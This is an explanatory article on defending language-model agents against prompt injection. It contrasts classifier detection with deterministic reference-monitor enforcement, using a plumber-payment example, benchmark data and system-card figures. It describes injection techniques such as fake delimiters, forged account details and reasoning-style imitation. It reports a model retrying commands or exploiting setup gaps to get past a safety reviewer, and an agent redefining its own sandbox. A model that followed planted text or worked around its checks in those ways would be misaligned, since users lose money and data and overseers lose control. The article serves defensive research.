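# Enforcing source-based restrictions in language-model agents: taint, provenance and their limits

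## How outside text reaches an agent's actions

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model requests actions, such as a mailbox search or a bank transfer, through software tools. The program carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then chooses the next step. Those results often contain text by strangers to the user, some of whom write it to steer the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents in which attackers reached private GitHub repositories this way, and others in which they used web-browsing agents to get into people's bank accounts.

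A source-based restriction limits an agent's actions according to where the data behind them came from. For example, a rule might let an agent send money only to accounts the user has recorded. The idea comes from older work in computer security, where provenance is the record of the sources and steps that produced a value, and taint is the label for data derived from an untrusted source. Such rules are hard to apply to language models because of the form in which text reaches them.

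### The agent loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. With tool calling, the developer describes each tool and its parameters in the prompt, and the model can answer with a request in a fixed format instead of ordinary prose. The surrounding program parses the request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the program then decides whether to run the call.

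Take an invented case. A user asks an agent to pay this month's plumbing invoice. The agent can search the user's address book, read the user's email and call `send_payment(account, amount)`. A run goes roughly like this:

1. The program assembles the opening messages: the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the descriptions of the tools, and the user's request.
2. It sends all of this to the model, which returns a request to look for plumbing invoices in the email.
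3. The program runs the search and appends the emails it finds to the conversation.
4. It sends the whole conversation, now longer, to the model again. The model asks for the plumber's entry in the address book, and the program appends that too.
5. On the next query the model requests `send_payment` with an account and an amount. The program makes the payment and appends the bank's confirmation.
6. The model writes a reply to the user instead of a tool call, and the loop ends.

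The context, meaning all the text the model receives at one step, grows with every step. An email from step 3 is still in the context when the model fills in the account number at step 5.

Costa and colleagues model a tool as a function f: D × str* → D × str. It takes the current state of the agent's surroundings (mailbox, files, bank balance) and some text arguments, and returns a new state and a piece of text. The new state is the tool's effect on the world, and the text goes back into the agent's context. Anyone who can change the state can therefore change the text that a tool returns later. For example, an outsider can change the state of a mailbox by sending it an email, without breaking in.

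### One sequence of tokens

Developers handle the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, describes how these messages are converted into a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) before the model receives them. Control tokens in the sequence show where each message begins. The choice of control tokens is a convention, and the page shows two models fine-tuned from the same base model that use different ones.

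OpenAI documents the format for its gpt-oss models with an example about the weather in San Francisco. After the weather tool returns 20 degrees and sunny weather, the program sends the model one long string. The string contains the system text, the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the user's question, the model's earlier reasoning, its tool request and the result, and it ends with a marker that opens the model's next turn.

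The model therefore gets evidence of where each piece of text came from. OpenAI also ranks the sources of conflicting instructions, with system text at the top and tool results at the bottom. But the markers and the ranking work only to the extent that training has taught the model to follow them. Nothing in the computation prevents a sentence in a tool result from changing the next tool call. A developer cannot simply block that influence, because an agent that looks something up has to be able to act on what it finds. NIST, the United States standards agency, attributes what it calls agent hijacking to this design, which combines trusted instructions and task data in "a unified input".

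In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to change what the agent does. In the direct form, the instructions arrive in the user's own message. In the indirect form, they arrive in material the agent picks up while working, which is the main worry for agents with tools. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs and an applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the system to approve it.

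### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a poorly written program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL. A visitor can then type punctuation that closes the quotation early, and the database runs the rest of the input as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query with a placeholder and passing the input separately. The query's structure is fixed before the input arrives, so nothing in the input can become a command.

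In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named prompt injection after SQL injection and hoped for the same fix, an interface that takes instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader told him that one GPT-3 model already did this, and that injections in the data input still worked. By April 2023, he had added a note that the fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

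A database parser can separate code from data because SQL has formal rules for which is which. The obstacle for language models is that natural language has no such rules, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) observes. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. A programmer quoted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) argued that SQL injection is a syntax error, so correcting the syntax removes it, while a successful prompt injection contains no error to correct. Willison also worried that a prompt which resists attack on one model may fail on the next version, so developers would have to start again with every upgrade.

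David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be eliminated. His conclusion applies to models that predict the next token from everything before it, and might not hold for a different architecture. For present systems, he proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate it into using. He advises relying mainly on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. In practice this means something like a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action against a rule before it runs.

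### Which text to distrust, and what to protect

Any such rule needs a notion of source, meaning the person, system or channel that a piece of data came from. Untrusted content is data that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. Researchers differ on which sources to trust. Narisetty and colleagues trust the system prompt and, with some reservations, what the user types. They distrust everything else, including web pages, files, email, tool results, stored memory and the output of other agents. Costa and colleagues decide separately for each tool, so a search of a company database can return trusted data while a search of the public web returns untrusted data. They also trust the tool descriptions, whereas Kim and colleagues count instructions hidden in an outside supplier's tool description as a separate type of attack.

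In the plumber example, the address book reaches the agent as a tool result, so under the stricter list it is as untrusted as any email, and the agent would have no trusted record of the account. Trusting the address book seems reasonable as long as only the user can add entries, but a mail program that saves contacts automatically from incoming messages would break that assumption.

An agent system needs to protect both integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that actions and data are protected from improper influence, and confidentiality means that data is protected from readers who have no permission to see it. One attack can break both. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of some project emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, an outsider has chosen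 its action and private mail has gone to someone without permission to read it.

A consequential action is a tool call with an effect that matters, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. Calls that appear only to read data can also have outside effects. Costa and colleagues note that a web search may leave traces that other people can observe, so a secret could leak through a search term.

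### Who gets to decide the payment

Suppose the mailbox search returns two emails. One is the plumber's genuine invoice for 240 euros. The other is from a stranger who claims that the plumber's account has changed and gives a new account number. The address book still has the account number that the user entered last year. Calling `send_payment(account, amount)` involves deciding whether to pay, which account to pay and how much to send, and these decisions should not all rely on the same source.

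Whether to pay is the user's decision, and the user made it by asking the agent to pay. If the user had asked only for a summary of the week's mail, the agent should not have paid any invoice in the mailbox, even a genuine one.

The address book is the best available source for the plumber's account, because the user wrote the entry. The stranger's email should not determine which account the agent pays, and arguably neither should the invoice, since it also came from outside and anyone can forge an invoice. But if the plumber changes banks, an agent that relies on the address book will pay the old account or have to stop and ask.

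The amount is harder to restrict because neither the user nor the address book can supply it. Only the plumber knows what the work cost, so the figure of 240 euros has to come from the invoice, which is untrusted content. A rule that no email may influence a payment would stop the stranger but also make the task impossible. A workable restriction has to treat the account and the amount differently. Even then, some risk remains, because a forged invoice for 2,400 euros could send too much money to the right plumber.

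The stranger's email contains a false statement, not an instruction. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection and list it separately from indirect prompt injection. They give attacker-supplied values for financial parameters as an example. A model that ignored every planted command could still pay the stranger, because taking payment details from email is a natural way to do what the user asked.

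### AgentDojo

Much of the published evidence on defences comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings in which an agent carries out realistic requests while some of its data contains an attacker's text. In one banking task, which is close to the plumber's case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. One attacker's goal in the banking setting is to have as much money as possible sent to another account. Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task (an attacker's goal), and each pair is one security case.

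| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The injections sit in places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. For each user task, the designers recorded a correct sequence of tool calls so that they could place the text where the agent will look. Ordinary code judges each run by inspecting the state of the simulated world before and after it. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

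The benchmark's two main measures are attack success rate, the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and utility, the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes. Researchers report utility both with and without an attack. For the plumber, utility would be the share of runs in which 240 euros reach the right account, and attack success rate the share in which money reaches the stranger. Neither number means much alone, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero.

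Comparing figures across papers takes some care because scoring rules and benchmark versions differ. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as solved under attack only if the run has no adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a way of training models against injections, allows a run to count as both a solved task and a successful attack, so one that paid both the plumber and the stranger could count as both. It also uses a later version of the benchmark with 949 cases, 560 of them in the workspace setting. The other three settings have as many cases as before, so workspace's share has risen from 38 to 59 per cent, and averages over all cases in the two versions are not directly comparable.

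A low attack success rate can also reflect a weak agent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, since a weak agent often fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Narisetty and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with no defence on a sample of workspace tasks and recorded no successful attacks. In the run they examined, the model read the injection in a calendar entry and continued answering the user's question. A zero attack success rate with a defence in that setting is no evidence that the defence works, so results need to include the undefended rate for the same model.

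Researchers still use AgentDojo widely; *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four of its settings. Its faults are fairly well known. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that the attacker's text sometimes replaces content the task needs. In the bill-paying task, the payment details are missing from the file, so the agent loses utility for failing at something no agent could do. *AgentDyn* (2026) finds most of the tasks relatively simple, with an average of three steps, which is short for work that people would want to hand over.

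AgentDojo's injection tasks are instructions to the agent, which leaves a further gap for the plumber example. Researchers can add other kinds of attack, but the standard figures mostly measure whether an agent obeys a planted command. They are little help in predicting whether it will believe a false account number.

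## The difference between detecting influence and enforcing a restriction

A developer who wants to keep the stranger's account number out of the plumber's payment could use detection, running a classifier over incoming email and dropping whatever looks like an attack. She could also use enforcement, having the program compare the account in every `send_payment` request with the address book and refuse to pay if the two differ. Either might stop this attack, but the classifier will stop the next one only if it flags the email, while the comparison will block any payment to an account that doesn't match the address book, whatever the email says.

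### Definitions

Detection means judging, with some error rate, whether untrusted influence is present. A typical detector scores a piece of text, and the developer picks a threshold above which the program treats the text as an attack. Some attacks score too low and get through (false negatives), and some harmless messages score too high (false positives). Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. Both rates are averages over a set of test examples, so they can be badly wrong for text that an attacker has written to look different.

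Training a model to ignore planted instructions has the same status. It produces no separate score, but the trained model still follows some planted instructions, and a developer can measure only how often.

Enforcement means blocking every action that breaks a stated rule, at a point the model cannot bypass. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) formalize this with a finite set A of action types and a function σ. The function takes a proposed action, its parameters and its context (such as the user's identity and the labels on the data) and returns either *allow* or *deny*. The language model can only propose actions. Ordinary code evaluates σ, and a separate adapter makes the tool call if σ returns *allow*. If σ is deterministic, covers every action and does not rely on a language model, no sequence of model outputs can lead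 to an action outside A or to one for which σ returns *deny*.

This is close to true by definition, but "no sequence" includes anything an attacker could persuade the model to write, even through attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Unlike a detector's error rate, which is measured on a sample of inputs, this result holds for all inputs as long as the assumptions are true. An engineer who doubts it can look for a false assumption, such as a second route to the bank, without guessing how clever future attackers will be.

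The guarantee is also limited to what Bhattarai and Vu call authorization security, meaning that forbidden actions do not happen. It does not cover overall safety. If someone has permission to send email, σ will allow them to send a harmful one. The address-book check would likewise allow the forged invoice for 2,400 euros. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent gets anything done, because a σ that always returns *deny* satisfies it. Enforcers have false positives too, such as blocking a payment to the plumber's genuine new account.

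### The reference monitor

A component that evaluates σ before every action is a reference monitor, an idea from James Anderson's 1972 work. Narisetty and colleagues list his three requirements: the system must always invoke the monitor, and the monitor must be tamperproof and small enough to verify. An agent's developer can fail to meet any of these requirements without noticing.

"Always invoked" means that every route to the effect passes through the check. Suppose the agent can also run commands on the user's computer, and the bank supplies a command-line program for making payments. If the check on `send_payment` blocks a payment to the stranger's account, the model could still make that payment from the command line, however good the check is.

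Both the monitor's code and the data it relies on have to be tamperproof. If the agent has an `add_contact` tool, an email could get the model to save the stranger as a contact and then pay him, and the address-book check would pass. Security researcher Ariel Fogel described a similar problem in a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). In some cases, he said, an agent's own output had redefined the boundaries of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

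A person can read the few lines of code that compare two account numbers and check that they are correct, but nobody can do this for a language model. A model acting as judge therefore fails the size requirement, however well it does in tests.

### Label, rule and checkpoint

Enforcing a source-based restriction takes a label, a rule and a checkpoint. In the plumber example, the label records that an account number came from an address-book entry the user typed. The rule requires the recipient's account number to carry that label. The checkpoint is the code that tests the rule before `send_payment` runs.

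If the system relies on a guess at any of these points, it will again have an error rate. If a language model reads each contact and infers whether the user or the mail program created it, some labels will be wrong, and the checkpoint will apply a correct rule to false information. If a model writes the rule, it may write one the user would not have wanted. If a model decides which calls are risky enough to check, some risky calls will go unchecked.

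Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the probabilities that the label, the rule and the checkpoint are wrong in a given run. The probability of a payment that the developer meant to forbid is then at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. If the rule and the checkpoint are never wrong but the labels are wrong in 3 per cent of runs, the system can fail in up to 3 per cent of runs. An attacker can raise this rate, because the 3 per cent is an average over ordinary data and the attacker will look for contacts that the model mislabels.

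An exact rule can also be a bad one. Fogel said that allow-lists, which permit only named commands, had made some attacks easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list.

### Systems that are hard to classify

Some products use a classifier to block actions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes an "auto mode" in which a classifier blocks tool calls it scores as potentially dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model assesses certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and blocks those it finds unsafe.

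Systems that block an action when a classifier scores it as dangerous are better counted as detection with a block attached. The developer wanted to stop dangerous actions, and the classifier only estimates which actions are dangerous. If the program never skips the classifier, the system does enforce a rule, but that rule covers only the actions this classifier scores as dangerous.

The block can fail even when the estimate is right. OpenAI tested what its models do immediately after Auto-review denies a request. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, tried to get round the denial in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands. In 0.3 per cent it exploited gaps in a poorly configured setup. GPT-6 Astra did neither. Retrying can work against a learned judge, which may score a reworded command differently, but not against code that compares account numbers.

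An auditor that reconstructs provenance after the run does not enforce anything, even if its reconstruction is perfect, because the stranger already has the money by then. The audit can still help recover a payment or find a weak rule. It could become part of an enforcement system if the program held the payment until the audit finished. The reconstruction would then serve as the label, and any estimate in it would count towards e₁.

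A fixed check that applies a policy written by a model is harder to classify. Progent, which tests each tool call against explicit privilege rules, can work this way. Narisetty and colleagues describe its check as deterministic and its policy as written by a language model. The system enforces the written policy exactly, but the policy is still a guess at what the user wanted. If the model sees only the user's request when it writes the policy, it can make mistakes, but a stranger's email cannot cause them. If it revises the policy during the run, after reading tool results, the email may influence the rule meant to contain it. Progent's developers evidently saw this danger, since they built attacks against their own policy-updating model.

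Asking the user to approve each action combines enforcement and detection in another way. The program can guarantee that no payment happens without a click. But the user will stop a wrong payment only if they notice that the account number has changed, so they are acting as a detector.

A system may even rely on the model to request approval. OpenAI's instructions to Astra include a confirmation policy for when to pause and ask. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, showing the model the policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra. Those reductions are useful, but a program that held every payment call until the user approved it would have allowed no unapproved payments through that tool.

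### Detectors and trained models under adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Some were for prompt injection and others for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's restrictions. For most of the twelve, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks exceeded 90 per cent against most of them.

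In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a text, observes how the defended system responds, and uses the result to propose a better one. In one version a language model rewrites the most promising candidates, and in another the researchers train the attacking model by reinforcement learning. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Four of the defences were detectors placed before or after the main model. The attacking program received each detector's confidence score as feedback. Its success rate was above 90 per cent against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and 71 per cent against PIGuard.

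Many of the successful texts contained nothing openly hostile and read like routine office procedure. A detector could catch them only by also flagging a lot of genuine office procedure, and Nasr and colleagues note that the detectors already had higher false positive rates than the other defences. Better classifiers would help only up to a point, because the stranger's email about a new account could match, word for word, the email a real plumber would send after changing banks.

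The MELON defence runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it presumably came from the data rather than the user. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack got past MELON 76 per cent of the time without any information about its design, by finding texts that triggered the harmful call only in the first run. When given full details of the design, the attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

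Training a model to resist injections worked no better. MetaSecAlign, which was trained this way, had an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's standard attacks and 96 per cent under the search attack. For two prompting methods, one that marks off parts of the text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, attack success rates rose from as low as 1 per cent to above 95 per cent.

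The tests favoured the attacker. Few outsiders can see a deployed detector's confidence score, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the benchmarks differed. All the results date from 2025 or use earlier models. They are still strong evidence that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts. None of the twelve defences was an enforcing system of the kind Bhattarai and Vu describe, so the results do not show how well such systems withstand adaptive attacks.

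### What developers' published rates mean

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection attacks on their own models, and these rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63.0 per cent within a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to coding environments, which appears to be a mistake. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 (November 2025) uses one, ten and a hundred attempts for Agent Red Teaming (ART), a tool-use benchmark built by the security firm Gray Swan. Its coding test uses one and 200 attempts, with success rates of 0.3 and 10.0 per cent when the model used extended thinking.

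If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ, or about 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The published figure is only a little lower for ten attempts, but 36 percentage points lower for a hundred.

The likely explanation is that some test cases are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts keep succeeding on the same weak cases and failing on the strong ones. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of succeeding on 63 per cent of cases and no chance on the other 37 per cent. The expected success rates would then be 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Fitting two numbers to three data points is weak evidence, but it shows how the curve could flatten.

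So Narisetty and colleagues go too far when they describe the failure probability as climbing towards certainty. But the average understates the risk to a user whose task is one of the weak cases. In the illustration, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts on a weak case succeeds is more than 99.9 per cent. Gray Swan also drew its attacks from a pool that had worked against several models, and Anthropic expects determined attackers to do better if they have time to study a specific weakness.

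Later system cards contain lower numbers, but the tests have also changed. Claude's coding, browser and mixed results below are for models with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, while the Astra result is for a version with safeguards enabled.

| Model and date of card | Test | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Tool use (ART) | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63.0% within 100 |
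| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Coding | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Mixed (1,130 attacks) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Mixed (1,810 attacks) | – | 8.5% within 15 |

Opus 5's coding result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Roughly one attempt in 180 succeeded, but the attacker broke about a third of the scenarios. The attacking tool, Gray Swan's Shade, also improves over time, so the two coding rows don't show that Claude got worse between November and July. Before the Opus 5 test, Gray Swan's attacker had already practised on the same scenarios with earlier models.

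The two companies' results on mixed tasks can't be safely compared either, because both used benchmarks from Gray Swan but with different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts in Anthropic's card and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra's resistance to indirect injections was 99.79 per cent, compared with 96.23 per cent for Sol. However, that test uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and Astra was trained with the same approach, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

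The most striking result came from the browser tests, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of the 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent of scenarios, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The scenarios are not a random sample, and each attacker had only ten attempts at each one. This is a very good test result, but no number of failed attacks can provide the kind of guarantee that an exact check gives.

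### The case for detection

Rules cover only the actions and sources that someone thought to write down. The forged invoice for 2,400 euros breaks no rule about accounts, but a detector might flag it because the plumber has never charged more than 300. Detection can also cover an agent's written answers. If the stranger's email leads the agent to tell the user something false about the plumber, there may be no tool call to block.

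Detectors also tend to reduce an agent's usefulness less than strict rules do. An agent with a detector can still take the amount from the genuine invoice, which a ban on all influence from email would prevent. Nasr and colleagues add that detectors are easy to deploy, because the developer doesn't have to change the main model, and that they stop unsophisticated attacks.

Because attacks are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 90 per cent of injections while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless mail. Out of 10,000 emails, it will flag about a hundred harmless ones and usually the one attack. If every flag interrupts the user, she may soon stop reading the warnings.

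Developers can also add detectors to a resistant model, with mixed results. In a separate browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0 per cent for the model alone, 7.6 per cent with its old safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. In computer-use tests of the older Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, safeguards cut the success rate at one attempt from 14.2 to 9.1 per cent. But within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 92.9 per cent of cases with the safeguards and 85.7 per cent without them. The increase is probably noise, because there were only 14 test cases, but there is no sign that the safeguards held off a persistent attacker.

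Auto mode pairs a classifier on outgoing actions with probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. The design is reasonable, but one text may be able to fool both, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several detectors combined. Developers can also combine detection with enforcement. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses detection tools alongside FIDES, which uses information-flow control to enforce restrictions deterministically.

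Detection helps most when catching one attempt prevents the next. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If a detector catches half of all attempts and the first catch ends the attack, the chance of succeeding before being caught is 0.5 / (0.5 + 50), or about 1 per cent.

This works only if the defender can shut the attacker out. A stranger who can open a new email account after every failure loses very little by being caught. Attackers can also reach many agents at once by placing text on a public web page. If a million agents read the page and 0.2 per cent follow the planted instruction, 2,000 attacks will succeed, possibly before anyone has looked at the first alert.

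## Whether a language model can be made to respect sources by itself

Developers would need fewer detectors and monitors if the model itself gave each piece of text only the authority its source deserves. This requires that each source be marked in a way an attacker's text cannot imitate, and that the model follow the marks. Engineers can now make marks that are very hard to forge, but getting a model to follow them reliably has proved much more difficult.

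### Delimiters and reserved tokens

The simplest mark is ordinary text. A developer puts an email between two rows of hash signs and tells the model that everything between them is data. An attacker can imitate the mark by typing a row of hash signs in the email, then writing as though the email had ended. Some attackers first add a fake answer to the user's request, so that the model appears to have finished that task and be starting another.

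*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes passing the prompt and the data to the system as two separate inputs, called a structured query. A front end, which is ordinary code, joins the two with reserved delimiter tokens. It also filters out anything in the data that could disrupt the format, so an email, for example, can't contain a real delimiter. A chat template gives similar protection if the software handles its control tokens properly. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that it does, and that text in one type of message can't be treated as another type.

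Attackers can still write text that resembles a delimiter. The program can always locate the end of the email because it inserted the delimiters, but the model has to learn to tell a real delimiter from an imitation.

### Fine-tuning on planted instructions

StruQ's training starts from a base model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, because ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to follow them wherever they appear in its input. Some training examples have an instruction only in the prompt. Others have an extra instruction in the data, and the target answer ignores it. On Llama and Mistral models, this training cut the success rate of every manually written attack in the tests to below 2 per cent. Attacks that used the model's gradients to optimise their text still succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama, down from 97 per cent.

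*SecAlign* (2024) replaced the single target answer with a pair. For an input x containing a planted instruction, the preferred answer y⁺ responds to the user's request and the rejected answer y⁻ responds to the planted one. Training minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] ),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one, relative to the original. SecAlign's developers did not regard it as a standalone solution.

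SecAlign also had a fault that only larger tests revealed. Its training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and Meta-SecAlign reports that models trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo the user's request often comes last, after the system message, so the agent ignored the user and returned nothing. A version of Llama-3.3-70B with this fault had an attack success rate of zero but completed 15.5 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.8 per cent for the undefended model.

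When Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data, without changing the loss function, utility rose to 84.5 per cent, with an attack success rate of 1.9 per cent. In the original training data, "ignore the last instruction" and "ignore instructions in the data" had produced the same answers, so training did not favour the rule the designers wanted. Moving the instructions removes the shortcut of ignoring the last one, but other shortcuts could remain. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated Meta-SecAlign, among other defences.

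### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only prompts from data. An instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, ranks several roles and trains the model to favour the higher one when instructions conflict. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini that year and later added a rank for developers. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the current order as system, developer, user and tool, and define the policy with sets. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

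Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should thus follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with everything above it, and ignore it if not.

This policy would not protect the plumber's payment. The user has asked the agent to pay the invoice, and the stranger has emailed asking for payment to a new account. Paying the invoice to the new account satisfies both requests, so the intersection is not empty and the stranger's instruction stands under the formula. A trained model may still treat the email as suspicious, but a model that followed the definition exactly would pay the stranger. The developer can create a conflict by stating in the system message that payments may go only to accounts in the address book. A reference monitor would enforce the same rule, but here enforcement depends on the model's training.

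Training on the hierarchy has improved. Guo and colleagues built tasks from simple high-ranking instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret or answering in a fixed format, and wrote a short program to check each one. An attacking model then searched for lower-ranking messages that made the current version of GPT-5-Mini fail, and reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-5-Mini for passing the checks. Its average score over 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, its score rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, which cut the failure rate by about two thirds, to 11.8 per cent. The training made chat answers slightly worse, and the share of wins against the older model o1 fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

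The boundary between user and tool matters most to agents, and it seems to be one of the weaker ones. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, found that models complied with the hierarchy in 84.6 per cent of conflicts between system and user, but only 69.6 per cent of those between user and tool. Several models resisted unauthorised tool calls better than planted instructions that changed the facts or the language of an answer. Researchers are still looking for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) puts one of two conflicting text-processing instructions in the system message and the other in the user's, then swaps them to make a second example. This looks like a sensible way to stop a model from judging an instruction by its wording, since the model has to follow the same sentence in one example and ignore it in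 the other.

### Role markers against style

A model could resist planted instructions because it detects that they came from a tool, or because they resemble attacks it was trained on. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by measuring how models represent roles internally.

They took ordinary web text that contained no instructions and put the same passages inside the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer and tool output. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the role from the model's hidden state at each token. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, they call the probability P(user | hₜ) the token's "Userness".

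Next they applied the probes to 200 real conversations. When they marked users' messages as tool output, average Userness was still between 76 and 88 per cent across four models, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20 per cent. They ran a similar test on one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, using text written in the style of the model's own reasoning. The probe gave "reasoning" an average probability of 85 per cent with the correct markers, 83 per cent with none, and 85 per cent when they marked the whole conversation as coming from the user.

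The probe readings also predicted which attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues placed the same command in web pages with 212 different framings, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2 per cent in the group with the lowest Userness to 70 per cent in the highest. In another experiment, they imitated a model's reasoning style to argue for harmful requests. These attacks succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when another model had rephrased the same argument in a neutral style.

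So an attacker who cannot forge a marker may still be able to make the model treat text as if it had that marker. Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries do not exist in the model's internal representations is too strong, because a probe reads one direction in the hidden state and the model may store the real source in another. They also changed the text rather than the hidden states, so a framing could have affected Userness and compliance separately. They probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

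Better perception of roles wouldn't settle the plumber's case either, because the stranger's email contains a false statement, not a command.

### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

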